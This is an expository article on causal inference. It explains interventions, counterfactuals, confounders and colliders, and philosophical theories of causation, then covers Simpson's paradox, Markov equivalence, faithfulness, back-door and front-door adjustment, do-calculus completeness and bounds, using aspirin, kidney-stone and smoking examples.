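# Causal Inference from Observation and Experiment, and Its Use in Machine Reasoning

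## What it means to say that one thing causes another

Causal inference is the study of how to establish that one thing brings about another, and how to measure the effect. Doctors do it when they ask whether a drug cures a disease, and courts do it when they ask whether a chemical made a particular worker ill. Philosophers have disputed the meaning of "cause" since antiquity. During the twentieth century, statisticians, economists and computer scientists expressed part of this dispute in mathematics, and researchers now use it to test whether machines can reason about causes.

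Most of that mathematics rests on an interventionist definition, in which X causes Y if changing X from outside the system, and letting the rest of the system respond, would change Y or its probability. The appeal of this definition is easier to see in a case where older definitions give the wrong answer.

### Three questions about an aspirin

Suppose that a thousand people have a headache one evening, half of them a mild one and half a severe one. Some take aspirin, and an hour later everyone notes whether the headache has gone. The figures below are invented, but they follow a common pattern in which people with severe headaches take aspirin more often.

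| Headache | Took aspirin | Of these, recovered | Took nothing | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 300 (60%) |

In the bottom row, people who took aspirin recovered less often than people who took nothing. This is a correct description and useful for prediction, since a friend who mentions having taken an aspirin tonight is less likely to recover than one who mentions having taken nothing. But it is a bad guide to whether to take aspirin, because within each kind of headache the recovery rate is 20 percentage points higher among people who took it. If severity is the only thing that influences both taking aspirin and recovery, then 65% of the thousand would recover if everyone took aspirin (90% of the mild half and 40% of the severe half), against 45% if nobody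 did. Ruth had a severe headache, took aspirin and recovered, but we cannot determine from these percentages whether she would have recovered without it.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory, ranked such questions in three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018): association, intervention and counterfactuals. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) keeps the ranking and calls the levels seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing is written P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases that show x. Doing is written P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when an outside intervention sets X to x. Imagining is written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have followed x in a case where x′ and y′ in fact occurred. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes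 that questions about doing typically look forward and counterfactual ones look back. Pearl put counterfactuals at the top because a model that can answer them can also answer the other two kinds of question. Later work proved that answers at a lower level do not in general determine the answers at a higher one.

A causal graph, or causal network, is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. In the headache graph, arrows run from severity to aspirin, from severity to recovery, and from aspirin to recovery. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Here it gives the correlation between aspirin and recovery the opposite sign from aspirin's real effect.

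Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the diagram includes. Aspirin works by reducing the body's output of prostaglandins, substances that heighten pain, so a fuller diagram would place prostaglandins between the tablet and the recovery. A variable on the route from cause to effect is called a mediator. A researcher who compared only people with equal prostaglandin levels would hide the effect under study.

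Aspirin can also upset the stomach, and so can a virus. An upset stomach is therefore a collider, a common effect of two variables. Taking aspirin and having the virus may be unrelated in the general population. Among people with upset stomachs, they are negatively correlated, because someone who took no aspirin must have an upset stomach for another reason and is more likely to have the virus. Doctors who saw only these patients might wrongly conclude that aspirin protects against the virus.

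The graph leaves out how strong the effects are. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and a noise term, and in the usual version the noise terms are independent of one another. For the headaches, let Y = 1 mean recovery, X = 1 aspirin and M = 1 a mild headache, and let U be a number that falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Then one equation that fits the table is:

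Y = 1 if U < 0.2 + 0.5M + 0.2X, and otherwise Y = 0.

For a person with a severe headache who takes no aspirin, the threshold is 0.2, and U falls below it in 20% of cases. Aspirin raises the threshold to 0.4. Under a second equation, people with severe headaches are more likely to take aspirin. The intervention do(X=1) replaces that second equation with X = 1 and leaves the recovery equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrow from severity to aspirin. People with severe headaches then make up half of those who take aspirin instead of four-fifths, and the recovery rate is 65%.

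We can apply the same model to Ruth in three steps. First, she recovered from a severe headache after taking an aspirin, so her U was below 0.4. Second, we set X to 0, for no aspirin. Third, we run the recovery equation again with the same U. She recovers without the aspirin only if U is below 0.2, which is half of the remaining range, so under this model the probability that she owed her recovery to the aspirin is one half.

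Statisticians often express these ideas without graphs. In a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended in the 1970s, every person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect on Ruth is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, because she either took the tablet or did not. Under the right conditions, researchers can estimate from data the average effect, which is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population. Here it is 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20. Under the equation above, 20% of people recover only if they take aspirin, 45% recover either way and 35% stay ill either way, so the average does not mean that everyone gets a little better.

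### Regularities, and causes that work only together

In 1748, David Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) sets out a version with three conditions: cause and effect are neighbours in space and time, the cause comes first, and events of the first kind are always followed by events of the second. This account is appealing because it needs no hidden power that passes from one billiard ball to the next, and a patient observer can check each condition.

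Yet aspirin does not always cure, and most people would still call it a cause of cures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) also gives an example of regularity without causation: salt that a sorcerer has hexed always dissolves in water, though the hex contributes nothing. Similarly, cocks crow before every sunrise but do not cause it. Single events are a further difficulty. A meteor probably killed the dinosaurs, but that cannot happen again, so it is hard to say which regularity makes the claim true. Hume followed his definition with what he presented as a paraphrase, that if the first object had not existed, the second never would have, but this is a counterfactual and makes a different claim from the definition.

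John Stuart Mill proposed in 1843 that the cause, properly speaking, is the whole collection of conditions, present and absent, that together guarantee the effect by a law of nature. The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave this idea its best-known form in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), using the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The experts know that the short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have burned the house, and not sufficient, since the fire also required flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. They mean that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the fire, though other sets could also have produced it. Mackie called this an INUS condition, from the initials of insufficient, necessary, unnecessary and sufficient. In symbols, fire occurs exactly when (A and X)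 or Y holds, where A is the short circuit, X is the rest of its set and Y covers all the other sufficient sets, and neither A nor X is enough alone.

To say that the short circuit caused this particular fire is also to say that the short circuit happened that night, the other conditions in its set were present, and no rival set was complete.

Oxygen belongs to every set of conditions that 
produces a fire, including the short circuit's and the arsonist's, yet fire reports don't name it. Mackie explained such omissions by what he called the causal field, the background against which someone asks what caused the fire. An investigator wants to know what distinguishes this house from other houses in ordinary air that did not burn, and oxygen was present in all of them. In a laboratory that works under nitrogen and produces sparks all day, an oxygen leak would be the cause of a fire and the sparks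 would be background. The choice of field affects what people call *the* cause, but removing either the spark or the oxygen would have prevented the fire whichever field they chose. It also makes no sense to ask what share of the fire each contributed, because the short circuit's effect depends entirely on whether oxygen is present.

When flammable material lies within reach and no sprinkler works, a short circuit always produces fire, so in that sense it is a deterministic cause. Even though the wiring is the same, an insurer who cannot see those conditions knows only how often short circuits start fires. If the conditions hold in 3 of every 100 short circuits, then short circuits start fires 3% of the time, and the insurer will treat the short circuit as a probabilistic cause, one that changes how likely its effect is without guaranteeing it.

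Mackie himself pointed out that his analysis can count something as a cause when it isn't, using an example that goes back to Bertrand Russell. Factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and a moment later workers in London go home. Suppose that nothing except five o'clock could have set off the Manchester hooters, and that everything else needed for five o'clock to end the working day in London is in place. Together with the sounding of the hooters, these conditions guarantee that the Londoners leave, and the sounding is an indispensable part of the set. The Manchester hooters therefore count as an INUS condition of a departure they have no influence on. Mackie's remedy was to require causal priority, which he first approximated by asking what an agent could have prevented. Silencing the Manchester hooters would not have kept the Londoners at work. Later regularity theorists have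 tried to avoid this requirement by removing redundant sets of conditions from the formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holger Andreas and Mario Günther argued in 2024 that the leading theories of this kind, including their own, can either reduce causes to regularities or apply to the widely discussed test cases, but not both.

### Raising the probability

If causes need not guarantee their effects, perhaps they only make them more likely. In the simplest version of this idea, C causes E when P(E | C) > P(E | not C). This definition allows for smokers who never get lung cancer, and it does not count the hex as a cause of the salt dissolving, because the hex doesn't change the probability of dissolving.

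Defining a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect fails in the case of a barometer. Suppose that air pressure drops on one day in five. The barometer needle falls on 95% of those days and 5% of the others, while storms come on 60% of the low-pressure days and 5% of the others. Then a storm comes on about 50% of the days when the needle falls and about 6% of the days when it does not. The falling needle raises the probability of a storm more than eightfold but has no effect on the weather. Probability-raising is also symmetric, since storms raise the probability of a falling needle too, so it does not distinguish cause from effect.

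Hans Reichenbach, in a 1956 book, and Patrick Suppes, in 1970, proposed the same solution. Once the air pressure is known, the barometer needle doesn't help predict the storm. In Reichenbach's phrase, pressure "screens off" the needle from the storm. They defined a cause as something that comes before its effect, raises its probability, and is not screened off from it by any earlier or simultaneous event. This definition correctly implies that the needle doesn't cause the storm.

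But a real cause can also fail to raise the probability of its effect. Suppose country people smoke much more than city people, and city air is an even stronger cause of lung cancer than cigarettes. Smokers as a whole may then have less lung cancer than non-smokers, even though smoking raises the risk in both places. The headache table contains the same reversal, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Nancy Cartwright proposed in 1979 that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every background context, with the other causes held constant. To apply this definition, one has to know which factors to hold constant. In the smoking example, they include city living but not tar in the lungs, because smoking works through the tar, and comparing people with equal tar would make smoking look harmless. Choosing these factors takes causal knowledge, so the definition cannot explain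 causes in terms of probabilities alone.

Requiring agreement in *every* context is also too strict for ordinary speech. John Dupré imagined a rare gene that makes smoking protective in the few who carry it. Few people who learned of such a gene would stop saying that smoking causes cancer. Dupré suggested judging whether something is a cause by its weighted average effect across a representative mix of contexts, which is what randomised trials estimate. Ellery Eells would instead call smoking a "mixed" cause in such a population, but this difference seems to be mostly about words, because he and Dupré would agree on who is helped and who is harmed.

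### Moving the needle by hand

A more direct test of the barometer is to push the needle down and see whether a storm follows. In the figures above, storms would come on 16% of days whether somebody forced the needle down every morning or held it up. In the interventionist notation, P(storm | do(needle falls)) = P(storm), even though P(storm | needle falls) is about three times as high. Pearl's account replaces the inequality between conditional probabilities with one between probabilities under interventions, so the cause must change the probability of the effect when something *sets* the cause.

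Setting a variable is a reliable test of what it causes only if it is set in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who reads the air pressure and then freely decides to move the barometer needle to match. The needle still predicts the storm without causing it. Similarly, when a doctor hands out a useless drug, patients may recover because they expect to. James Woodward, the philosopher who with Pearl did most to develop the approach, therefore attaches conditions to an intervention on X with respect to Y. The intervention must control X completely, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as handing out the drug does by raising patients' expectations. It must not result from a cause that affects Y by such a route, as the experimenter's choice results from the air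 pressure. Finally, it must leave Y's other causes unchanged, apart from any on the path from the intervention through X to Y.

An equation is causal when it also describes what an intervention would do. Suppose Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = (b + ac)X + W, where W = cU + V. The rewritten pair has the same solutions as the original, so both fit the same observations, but they differ about interventions when read causally. Under the original pair, an intervention that raises Y by one unit raises Z by c, whereas under the rewritten pair it leaves Z unchanged, because there is no arrow from Y to Z.

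Critics have long complained that the account is circular, because intervening on something is already a way of causing it to change. This is a correct objection to any attempt to reduce causes to something simpler, and interventionists mostly concede it. But an experimenter can test one causal claim by relying on others. To find out whether a barometer's needle affects storms, she must know how her hand affects the needle and air pressure, but she can learn from the experiment whether the needle affects storms.

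Pearl and Woodward count any process with the right causal profile as an intervention, whether or not a human carries it out. Peter Menzies and Huw Price had tied causation to the experience of acting as a free agent, which makes it awkward to say that the Moon causes the tides. For Pearl and Woodward, that claim concerns what would happen to the tides if the Moon's pull changed. Their account also counts more things as causes than some philosophers accept. A gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death, since a change in whether she waters it would change whether it dies. Philosophers who think of causation as a physical process that carries energy or momentum deny this, because nothing passed from the gardener to the plant. In medicine, law and policy, people usually want the broader list of causes.

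### Is the noise ignorance or chance?

The headache equation is deterministic: fix the severity, the aspirin and U, and recovery follows. People who cannot see U nevertheless find a recovery rate of 40%. Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, state the recipe in general form. Take a deterministic model, pick a noise variable that feeds into only one other variable, and average over it. What remains is a probability for that variable given its other causes:

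P(y | causes) = the sum of P(u) over all values u for which the equation gives y.

Conversely, adding a suitable noise variable to each equation turns any probabilistic causal model into a deterministic one. We therefore cannot tell from the recovery rates alone whether U stands for unmeasured facts about Ruth, such as how fast her stomach absorbs the tablet, or for a chance event with no cause. Wood and Spekkens allow the probabilities to be interpreted as degrees of belief, frequencies or propensities in nature, and their conclusions hold under any of the three interpretations.

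The philosopher Wesley Salmon held that causes need not determine their effects, and that a statistical association is enough for causation if no earlier factor screens it off. Papineau (1978) kept the traditional view that causes determine their effects, and tried to explain how statistics could still be evidence about causes. There is a good case for Papineau's view in medicine, because new measurements often reduce the unexplained variation. A drug that works in 40% of patients may turn out to work in nearly all patients with one gene variant and in hardly any of the rest.

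Quantum physics poses a problem for that picture. Suppose two particles travel from a common source to two distant laboratories. In each laboratory, a physicist picks one of two measurements at random and gets one of two results. The pair of results earns a point if they agree, unless both physicists picked their second measurement, in which case it earns a point if they differ. If the particles carry fixed answers from the source, those answers can earn a point for at most three of the four combinations of measurements, so the average score cannot exceed 75%. This limit is an example of a Bell inequality, named after the physicist John Bell. Quantum theory predicts scores of up to about 85%, and experiments have exceeded the 75% limit.

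Letting chance decide the results when the particles arrive does not help, because the source could have made the same random choices in advance and sent the results along with the particles. An influence faster than light, from one laboratory to the other, could produce the score. But it would be odd that nobody can use this influence to send a message, because the results in one laboratory have the same frequencies whatever is measured in the other. Wood and Spekkens show that any causal model of the ordinary kind that reproduces these correlations needs fine-tuning, meaning that the influences must have exactly the strengths at which their effects cancel in everything that can be observed in either laboratory alone. Models in which a hidden factor influences the physicists' choices of measurement also need fine-tuning, as do the models Wood and Spekkens examine in which causes act backwards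 in time.

This makes it hard to maintain both that all noise comes from our ignorance of local facts and that the usual rules for causal graphs hold at every scale. It does not prove that nature is random, because a deterministic theory with faster-than-light influences is still possible if we accept the fine-tuning it requires.

Little of this matters when deciding what to do about headaches or house fires, because the recovery rate under do(X=1) is 65% on either reading. It does matter when we ask whether Ruth would have recovered without aspirin. If U is a fact about her body that evening, the question has a true answer, and the probability under the model that she would have recovered is one half. If U is pure chance, it would arguably have been drawn afresh on an evening without aspirin, and her chance of recovery would then have been 20%.

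### From a general risk to a single case

Courts and patients ask Ruth's question all the time, usually about harm. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did in fact occur. In the notation of potential outcomes,

PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).

Let 1,000 workers handle a solvent and 90 of them fall ill, while 10 fall ill among 1,000 who never touched it. The risk ratio RR is 9% divided by 1%, or 9. If there is no confounding, the exposed workers would have had about 10 cases anyway. If in addition the solvent never prevents the illness in anyone, those 10 people are among the 90. The solvent then made the difference in the other 80 cases, and 80/90 is about 0.89. The general formula is

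PN = 1 − 1/RR,

which for RR = 9 gives 1 − 1/9, the same 0.89.

The result depends on both assumptions. If the solvent workers were less healthy to begin with and would have had 45 cases without exposure, the probability falls to one half. If the solvent protects a few people while harming others, some of the 10 who would have fallen ill anyway are not among the 90, and the solvent accounts for more than 80 of the cases. Tian and Pearl show that without the no-prevention assumption the formula gives only a lower bound, so the probability in this example could be anywhere between 0.89 and 1.

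Randomised trials remove the confounding but still leave that gap. Suppose that, among people with severe headaches, 40% recover only with aspirin, 20% recover only without it and 40% do not recover either way. The recovery rates are still 40% with aspirin and 20% without it, as in the table, but now everyone who recovers after taking aspirin recovers because of it. The probability that aspirin caused Ruth's recovery is therefore one in this population, whereas under the threshold equation it was one half. A trial that recorded only severity, treatment and recovery could not distinguish the two cases, however large it was.

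American courts have often used the formula as a rule of thumb. The civil standard of proof is "more probable than not", and a risk ratio above 2 puts the probability of necessity above one half. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) cites the 2004 breast-implant litigation, in which a federal court in California required a doubling of the risk as proof that implants had caused a given woman's cancer. If there is no confounding, a plaintiff who passes this test has met the standard, but some who fail it may have met the standard too. In an example from the same paper, a treatment raises the risk of a bad outcome from 10% to 40% in one half of the population and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other half. Overall the risk falls from 45% to 25%, a risk ratio of 5/9. Yet of the 25 bad outcomes per 100 treated people, at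 least 15 would not have happened without the treatment, so the probability of necessity is at least 0.6.

Even when both assumptions hold, 0.89 is an average over everyone who was exposed and fell ill. In the solvent example, one worker in ten might carry a gene that affects the risk. Carriers would have a 10% risk without exposure and a 15% risk with it, while non-carriers would get the illness only if exposed. The totals would still be 10 and 90. For a sick non-carrier, the solvent was certainly necessary. For a sick carrier, the probability that it was necessary is 5 in 15, or one third, and a court that applied 0.89 to her would reach the wrong verdict. Uncertainty about exposure also lowers the figure. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) multiplies the probability of causation by the probability that the person was exposed, given the illness and other facts known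 about her. With a 70% chance of exposure, 0.89 becomes 0.62.

Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, the chance that a healthy, unexposed person would have fallen ill if exposed. For the solvent, under the same two assumptions, it is (0.09 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 8%. The solvent was probably necessary in the cases that occurred, but it leaves most people exposed to it unharmed. Necessity is sometimes the wrong test. If two arsonists each start a fire that would have destroyed a house on its own, neither fire was necessary, but almost everyone would still hold at least one of the arsonists responsible.

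The cause of a single event is usually established by evidence about that event. Mackie's experts traced the path of the fire through the house and checked that nothing else on the premises could have started it, rather than consulting a table of how often short circuits start fires.

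## What can be proved about learning causes from data

Mackie's experts could inspect the wiring in the burnt house, but a researcher with only a table of measurements must infer causes from how the measurements vary together. We can prove in advance some of what the researcher can and cannot learn this way, however many rows the table has.

### Different graphs, same data

Suppose a survey records poor sleep (X), stress (Z) and headaches (Y). Suppose also that sleep and headaches are connected only through stress, and that the three have no other common causes. The arrow between X and Z and the arrow between Z and Y can each point either way, which gives four possible causal graphs. Two variables are independent if knowing one does not help to predict the other.

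| Graph | Meaning | X and Y independent overall? | Independent among people with equal stress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | Poor sleep causes stress, which causes headaches | No | Yes |
| X ← Z ← Y | Headaches cause stress, which causes poor sleep | No | Yes |
| X ← Z → Y | Stress causes both | No | Yes |
| X → Z ← Y | Both cause stress | Yes | No |

In the first three graphs, a woman's sleep helps us predict her headaches only because it is a clue to her stress, so it no longer helps once we know how stressed she is. In the fourth graph, stress is a collider, like the upset stomach in the aspirin example, so among very stressed people, good sleepers have more headaches than poor sleepers.

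The first three graphs have more in common than this pattern, because any set of frequencies that fits one of them fits all three exactly. The first gives the probability of any combination as P(x) P(z | x) P(y | z). Since P(x) P(z | x) equals P(z) P(x | z), the product equals P(z) P(x | z) P(y | z), which is the formula for the third graph. A similar step leads to the second. A survey of every person on Earth could therefore rule out the fourth graph but could not help us choose among the others. Yet better sleep would relieve headaches only if the first graph is correct, and painkillers would improve sleep only if the second is.

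Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and together they form a Markov equivalence class. Thomas Verma and Pearl showed that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures, a result restated in *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* (2021). A v-structure is a collider whose two causes have no arrow between them. The 25 possible graphs of three variables fall into 11 classes. The largest class consists of the six graphs in which every pair has an arrow. These graphs imply no independences, so the direction of their arrows cannot be learned from independences.

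Researchers summarise a class in an essential graph, which has an arrow where all members agree on the direction and a plain line where they differ. In an example from *Exact Graph Learning via Integer Programming* (2026), variables 2 and 3 both cause variable 4, and variable 1 is connected to 2 and 3. The arrows into 4 form a v-structure, so their direction is certain. The two lines at variable 1 can be directed in three of the four possible ways, because the fourth would make variable 1 a collider too. Procedures that search for a graph usually aim for the class rather than a single member.

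Stronger assumptions can distinguish between equivalent graphs. If every causal relationship is linear and all the noise terms are normally distributed with the same variance, then in a two-variable graph the effect varies more than the cause, so the data are enough to determine the direction of the arrow. But a researcher seldom has grounds to assume that the noise in stress has the same variance as the noise in sleep.

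### When two paths cancel

Researchers use the Markov condition to derive independences from a causal graph. *Size of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes in Random DAG Models* (2019) states that, given its direct causes, each variable is independent of every variable it does not affect, either directly or indirectly. A structural causal model with independent noise terms always meets this condition, but a graph that omits a common cause may not.

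Inferring a missing arrow in the graph from an independence in the data requires a second assumption, called faithfulness. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, define it to mean that there are no independences beyond those the Markov condition implies.

Faithfulness can fail when a cause acts along two paths. Imagine that each weekly hour of exercise takes 50 grams off a person's weight over a month but also leads her to eat one extra snack a week, which adds 50 grams:

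snacks = hours + noise

weight gain = 50 × snacks − 50 × hours + noise

If we substitute the first equation into the second, the hours cancel out, so exercise and weight gain are independent even though there is an arrow from exercise to weight gain. Snacks still correlate with both, and among people who eat the same number of snacks, those who exercise more gain less. A collider, exercise → snacks ← weight gain, would produce the same pattern. A researcher who assumed faithfulness would therefore conclude that gaining weight makes people snack and that exercise has no influence on weight. A trial that randomised only exercise would also find no effect, because the total effect is zero. To see the direct effect, the experimenter would have to control the snacks as well.

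The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. In a linear model with three variables, where aij is the direct effect of variable i on variable j, the total effect of the first variable on the third is zero only if a13 = −a12 × a23. If the coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, this has probability zero. The fine-tuning that Wood and Spekkens found in causal models of quantum correlations is a cancellation of the same kind.

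But with a finite sample, a near-cancellation is almost as harmful as an exact one. Uhler and colleagues simulated 10,000 random graphs for each combination of size and density, with coefficients between −1 and 1. Among graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, about 90% had at least one correlation, with or without other variables held constant, that was smaller than 0.01 even though the graph did not force it to be zero. It takes tens of thousands of observations to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero. Excluding weak coefficients helped in sparse graphs but made little difference in dense ones.

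Real systems need not resemble random graphs, and the problem is worse in some of them because they cancel effects by design. A good thermostat, for example, keeps the indoor temperature steady by cancelling the effect of the weather. The problem mostly goes away when the researcher knows the order in which the variables arise, because she can then test each possible arrow separately while holding the earlier variables constant.

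### Adjusting for stone size

Researchers often know much of the graph already and want to measure one effect in it. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, calls an effect identifiable if we can compute it uniquely from the frequencies of the observed variables, given the graph. We can prove that an effect is not identifiable by constructing two models that have the same graph and frequencies but different values for the effect.

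The most common method of identification is back-door adjustment. A back-door path from X to Y starts with an arrow *into* X, as in aspirin ← severity → recovery, and it can create a correlation that is not an effect of X. Holding a variable on the path constant blocks the path, unless the variable is a collider. A collider blocks the path by itself, and holding it or one of its effects constant opens the path. A set of variables Z meets the back-door criterion if X affects none of them and they block every back-door path from X to Y. In that case

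P(y | do(x)) = the sum over all z of P(y | x, z) P(z).

The formula averages the groups' rates of y, weighting each group by its share of the whole population rather than its share of those who received the treatment.

A standard example comes from *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (1986), a British study of kidney stones. It counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B was surgery through a small puncture.

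| Stones | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Overall B looks better, yet A did better with small stones and with large ones. This is Simpson's paradox, the reversal already seen in the headache table. Doctors gave open surgery to 77% of the patients with large stones and to only 24% of those with small ones, so A had most of the hard cases. Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim (2021), in *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary*, apply the back-door formula to these figures. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% large ones, so the estimated success rates if everyone received the same treatment are:

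A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833

B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

Adjusted for stone size, A leads by about 83% to 78%, nearly the mirror image of the raw comparison.

### Why the table is not enough

We can't tell from the numbers alone whether to adjust. Suppose the same figures came from a trial that assigned 700 patients to drug A or drug B by coin toss, and the rows recorded normal or high blood pressure a month *after* treatment. Blood pressure would then be normal in 270 of the 350 patients on B but in only 87 of the 350 on A. If B works partly by lowering blood pressure, comparing patients with equal blood pressure would remove part of its benefit. The bottom row would be the right one to use, and B would be the better drug. *Causal Theories* (2013) works through a table of this kind and reaches the same conclusion. We adjust for stone size because it influenced which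 treatment patients received, but not for blood pressure, because it is an effect of the treatment.

It is also possible for both comparisons to be wrong. Suppose stones grow larger the longer a patient waits, and faster in patients with a certain body chemistry. Suppose too that doctors prefer open surgery after a long wait, whatever the size of the stone, and that the chemistry makes any treatment less likely to succeed. Stone size is then a confounder and also a collider, on the path

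treatment ← waiting time → stone size ← chemistry → success.

Stone size confounds the comparison unless the researcher adjusts for it. But adjusting for size alone introduces another bias, because among patients with equal stones, those who waited longer tend to have the more favourable chemistry, which makes open surgery look better than it is. To remove this bias, the researcher must also record either the waiting time or the chemistry. *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reports Pearl's view that the right answer may lie in the combined data, the divided data or neither, but finds no published example of "neither" and suggests that it may be a mathematical artifice. The waiting-time example is an invented case of "neither", but it could plausibly occur in a hospital.

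The computer scientist Léon Bottou argues in *Confounding* (2018) that most people trust the divided kidney-stone table because they assume that the way success depends on the patient's condition and the procedure would stay the same if doctors chose procedures differently. He adds that the availability of an experienced surgeon, which the records do not include, could have influenced both the choice of procedure and the outcome. Adjusting for it might reverse the answer again.

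### Going through the front door

Sometimes nobody has measured the confounder. In the 1950s, some sceptics suggested that a gene might cause both lung cancer and a craving for nicotine, so that smokers would have more cancer even if smoking were harmless. Without a measurement of the gene, back-door adjustment is impossible. Pearl showed that the effect of smoking on cancer can still be estimated using a measured mediator, such as tar in the lungs, if three conditions hold: smoking affects cancer only through tar, no open back-door path connects smoking to tar, and adjusting for smoking blocks every back-door path from tar to cancer.

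In an invented population, half the people smoke. Heavy tar deposits occur in 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, and the cancer rates are as follows.

| | Heavy tar | Light tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 20% | 15% |
| Non-smokers | 10% | 5% |

The calculation has two stages. Nothing confounds smoking and tar, so smoking raises the probability of heavy tar from 10% to 90%. The relation between tar and cancer is confounded, because smokers have more tar and also carry the gene more often, but holding smoking constant blocks that path. Averaged over the two equal halves of the population, the cancer rate would be 15% if everyone had heavy tar and 10% if everyone had light tar. Combining the stages gives 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 10% = 14.5% if everyone smoked and 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 10% = 10.5% if nobody did. In the raw data, 19.5% of smokers and 5.5% of non-smokers get cancer. Smoking therefore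 accounts for 4 of the 14 percentage points, and the gene for the other 10. In general,

P(y | do(x)) = the sum over z of P(z | x) × [the sum over x′ of P(y | x′, z) P(x′)].

The method is elegant, but its conditions are hard to meet. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, remarks that many discussions of it leave out how credible it is in practice. He illustrates two objections by the statistician David Freedman: the gene might also affect how much tar builds up, and smoking might cause cancer by routes other than tar. Either would make the formula wrong, and nobody could detect the second from the three measured variables. According to *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* (2019), Freedman thought that carefully designed population studies, not models of this sort, had refuted the gene theory.

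### A complete set of rules, and its limits

Pearl derived both formulas from three rules, known as the do-calculus, for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. The first rule lets us drop an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome. The second lets us replace do(z) with the observation z if no open back-door path connects Z to the outcome. The third lets us drop do(z) if setting Z would not affect the outcome. We check the exact condition for each rule by deleting certain arrows from the graph and looking for open paths.

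The kidney-stone adjustment needs two of them. Ordinary probability gives

P(success | do(A)) = the sum over sizes s of P(success | do(A), s) P(s | do(A)).

Choosing an operation does not change the size of the stone a patient arrived with, so the third rule lets us replace P(s | do(A)) with P(s). Conditioning on stone size blocks the only back-door path, so the second rule lets us replace P(success | do(A), s) with P(success | A, s). The expression now contains no interventions, and every term in it can be estimated from the hospital's records.

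Pearl conjectured that these rules were sufficient to derive every identifiable effect. In 2006, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved this, and Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta proved it independently in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*. Given a causal graph, with or without hidden variables, and complete observational data on the measured variables, either the rules lead to a formula for the effect or no formula exists. Both proofs rest on algorithms that determine which is the case. If an effect is proved not to be identifiable, no statistical method can recover it without further assumptions or different data.

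The guarantee does not extend to every mixture of data. In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) gave the first general definition of completeness, confirmed the earlier results under it, and found a case where the rules fail. Their example has four measured variables (X, Z, T and W) and one hidden variable. One data set covers X and Z, another X and T, and a third Z and W. Together these determine how W and T vary jointly, but no sequence of do-calculus rules and standard probability steps can derive the result. Kivva and colleagues compare this to equations of the fifth degree, which have solutions even though no general formula in roots produces them. When researchers combine partial data sets, failing to derive an effect with the do-calculus therefore does not prove that the data cannot determine it.

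### Bounds

An effect that is not identifiable may still be confined to a range. Suppose we assume nothing about how the doctors chose treatments. Of the 350 patients who had open surgery (A), 273 recovered, but we don't know how many of the other 350 would have recovered with it. If everyone had received A, between 273 and 623 of the 700 would have recovered, or 39% to 89%. For B the range is 41% to 91%. The difference between A and B could therefore be anything from 52 percentage points in favour of B to 48 in favour of A. Data from more patients would not show which treatment is better, because a range calculated this way is always 100 points wide and always includes zero.

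A modest assumption narrows the range considerably. Suppose the patients who had open surgery (A) were the harder cases, who would on average have done no better than the others under either treatment. Then the patients who had B would have done at least as well with A as the patients who actually had A, so the success rate if everyone had A is at least 78%. By the same reasoning, the success rate if everyone had B is at most 83%. This reduces B's largest possible advantage from 52 points to less than 5, without using any information about stone size.

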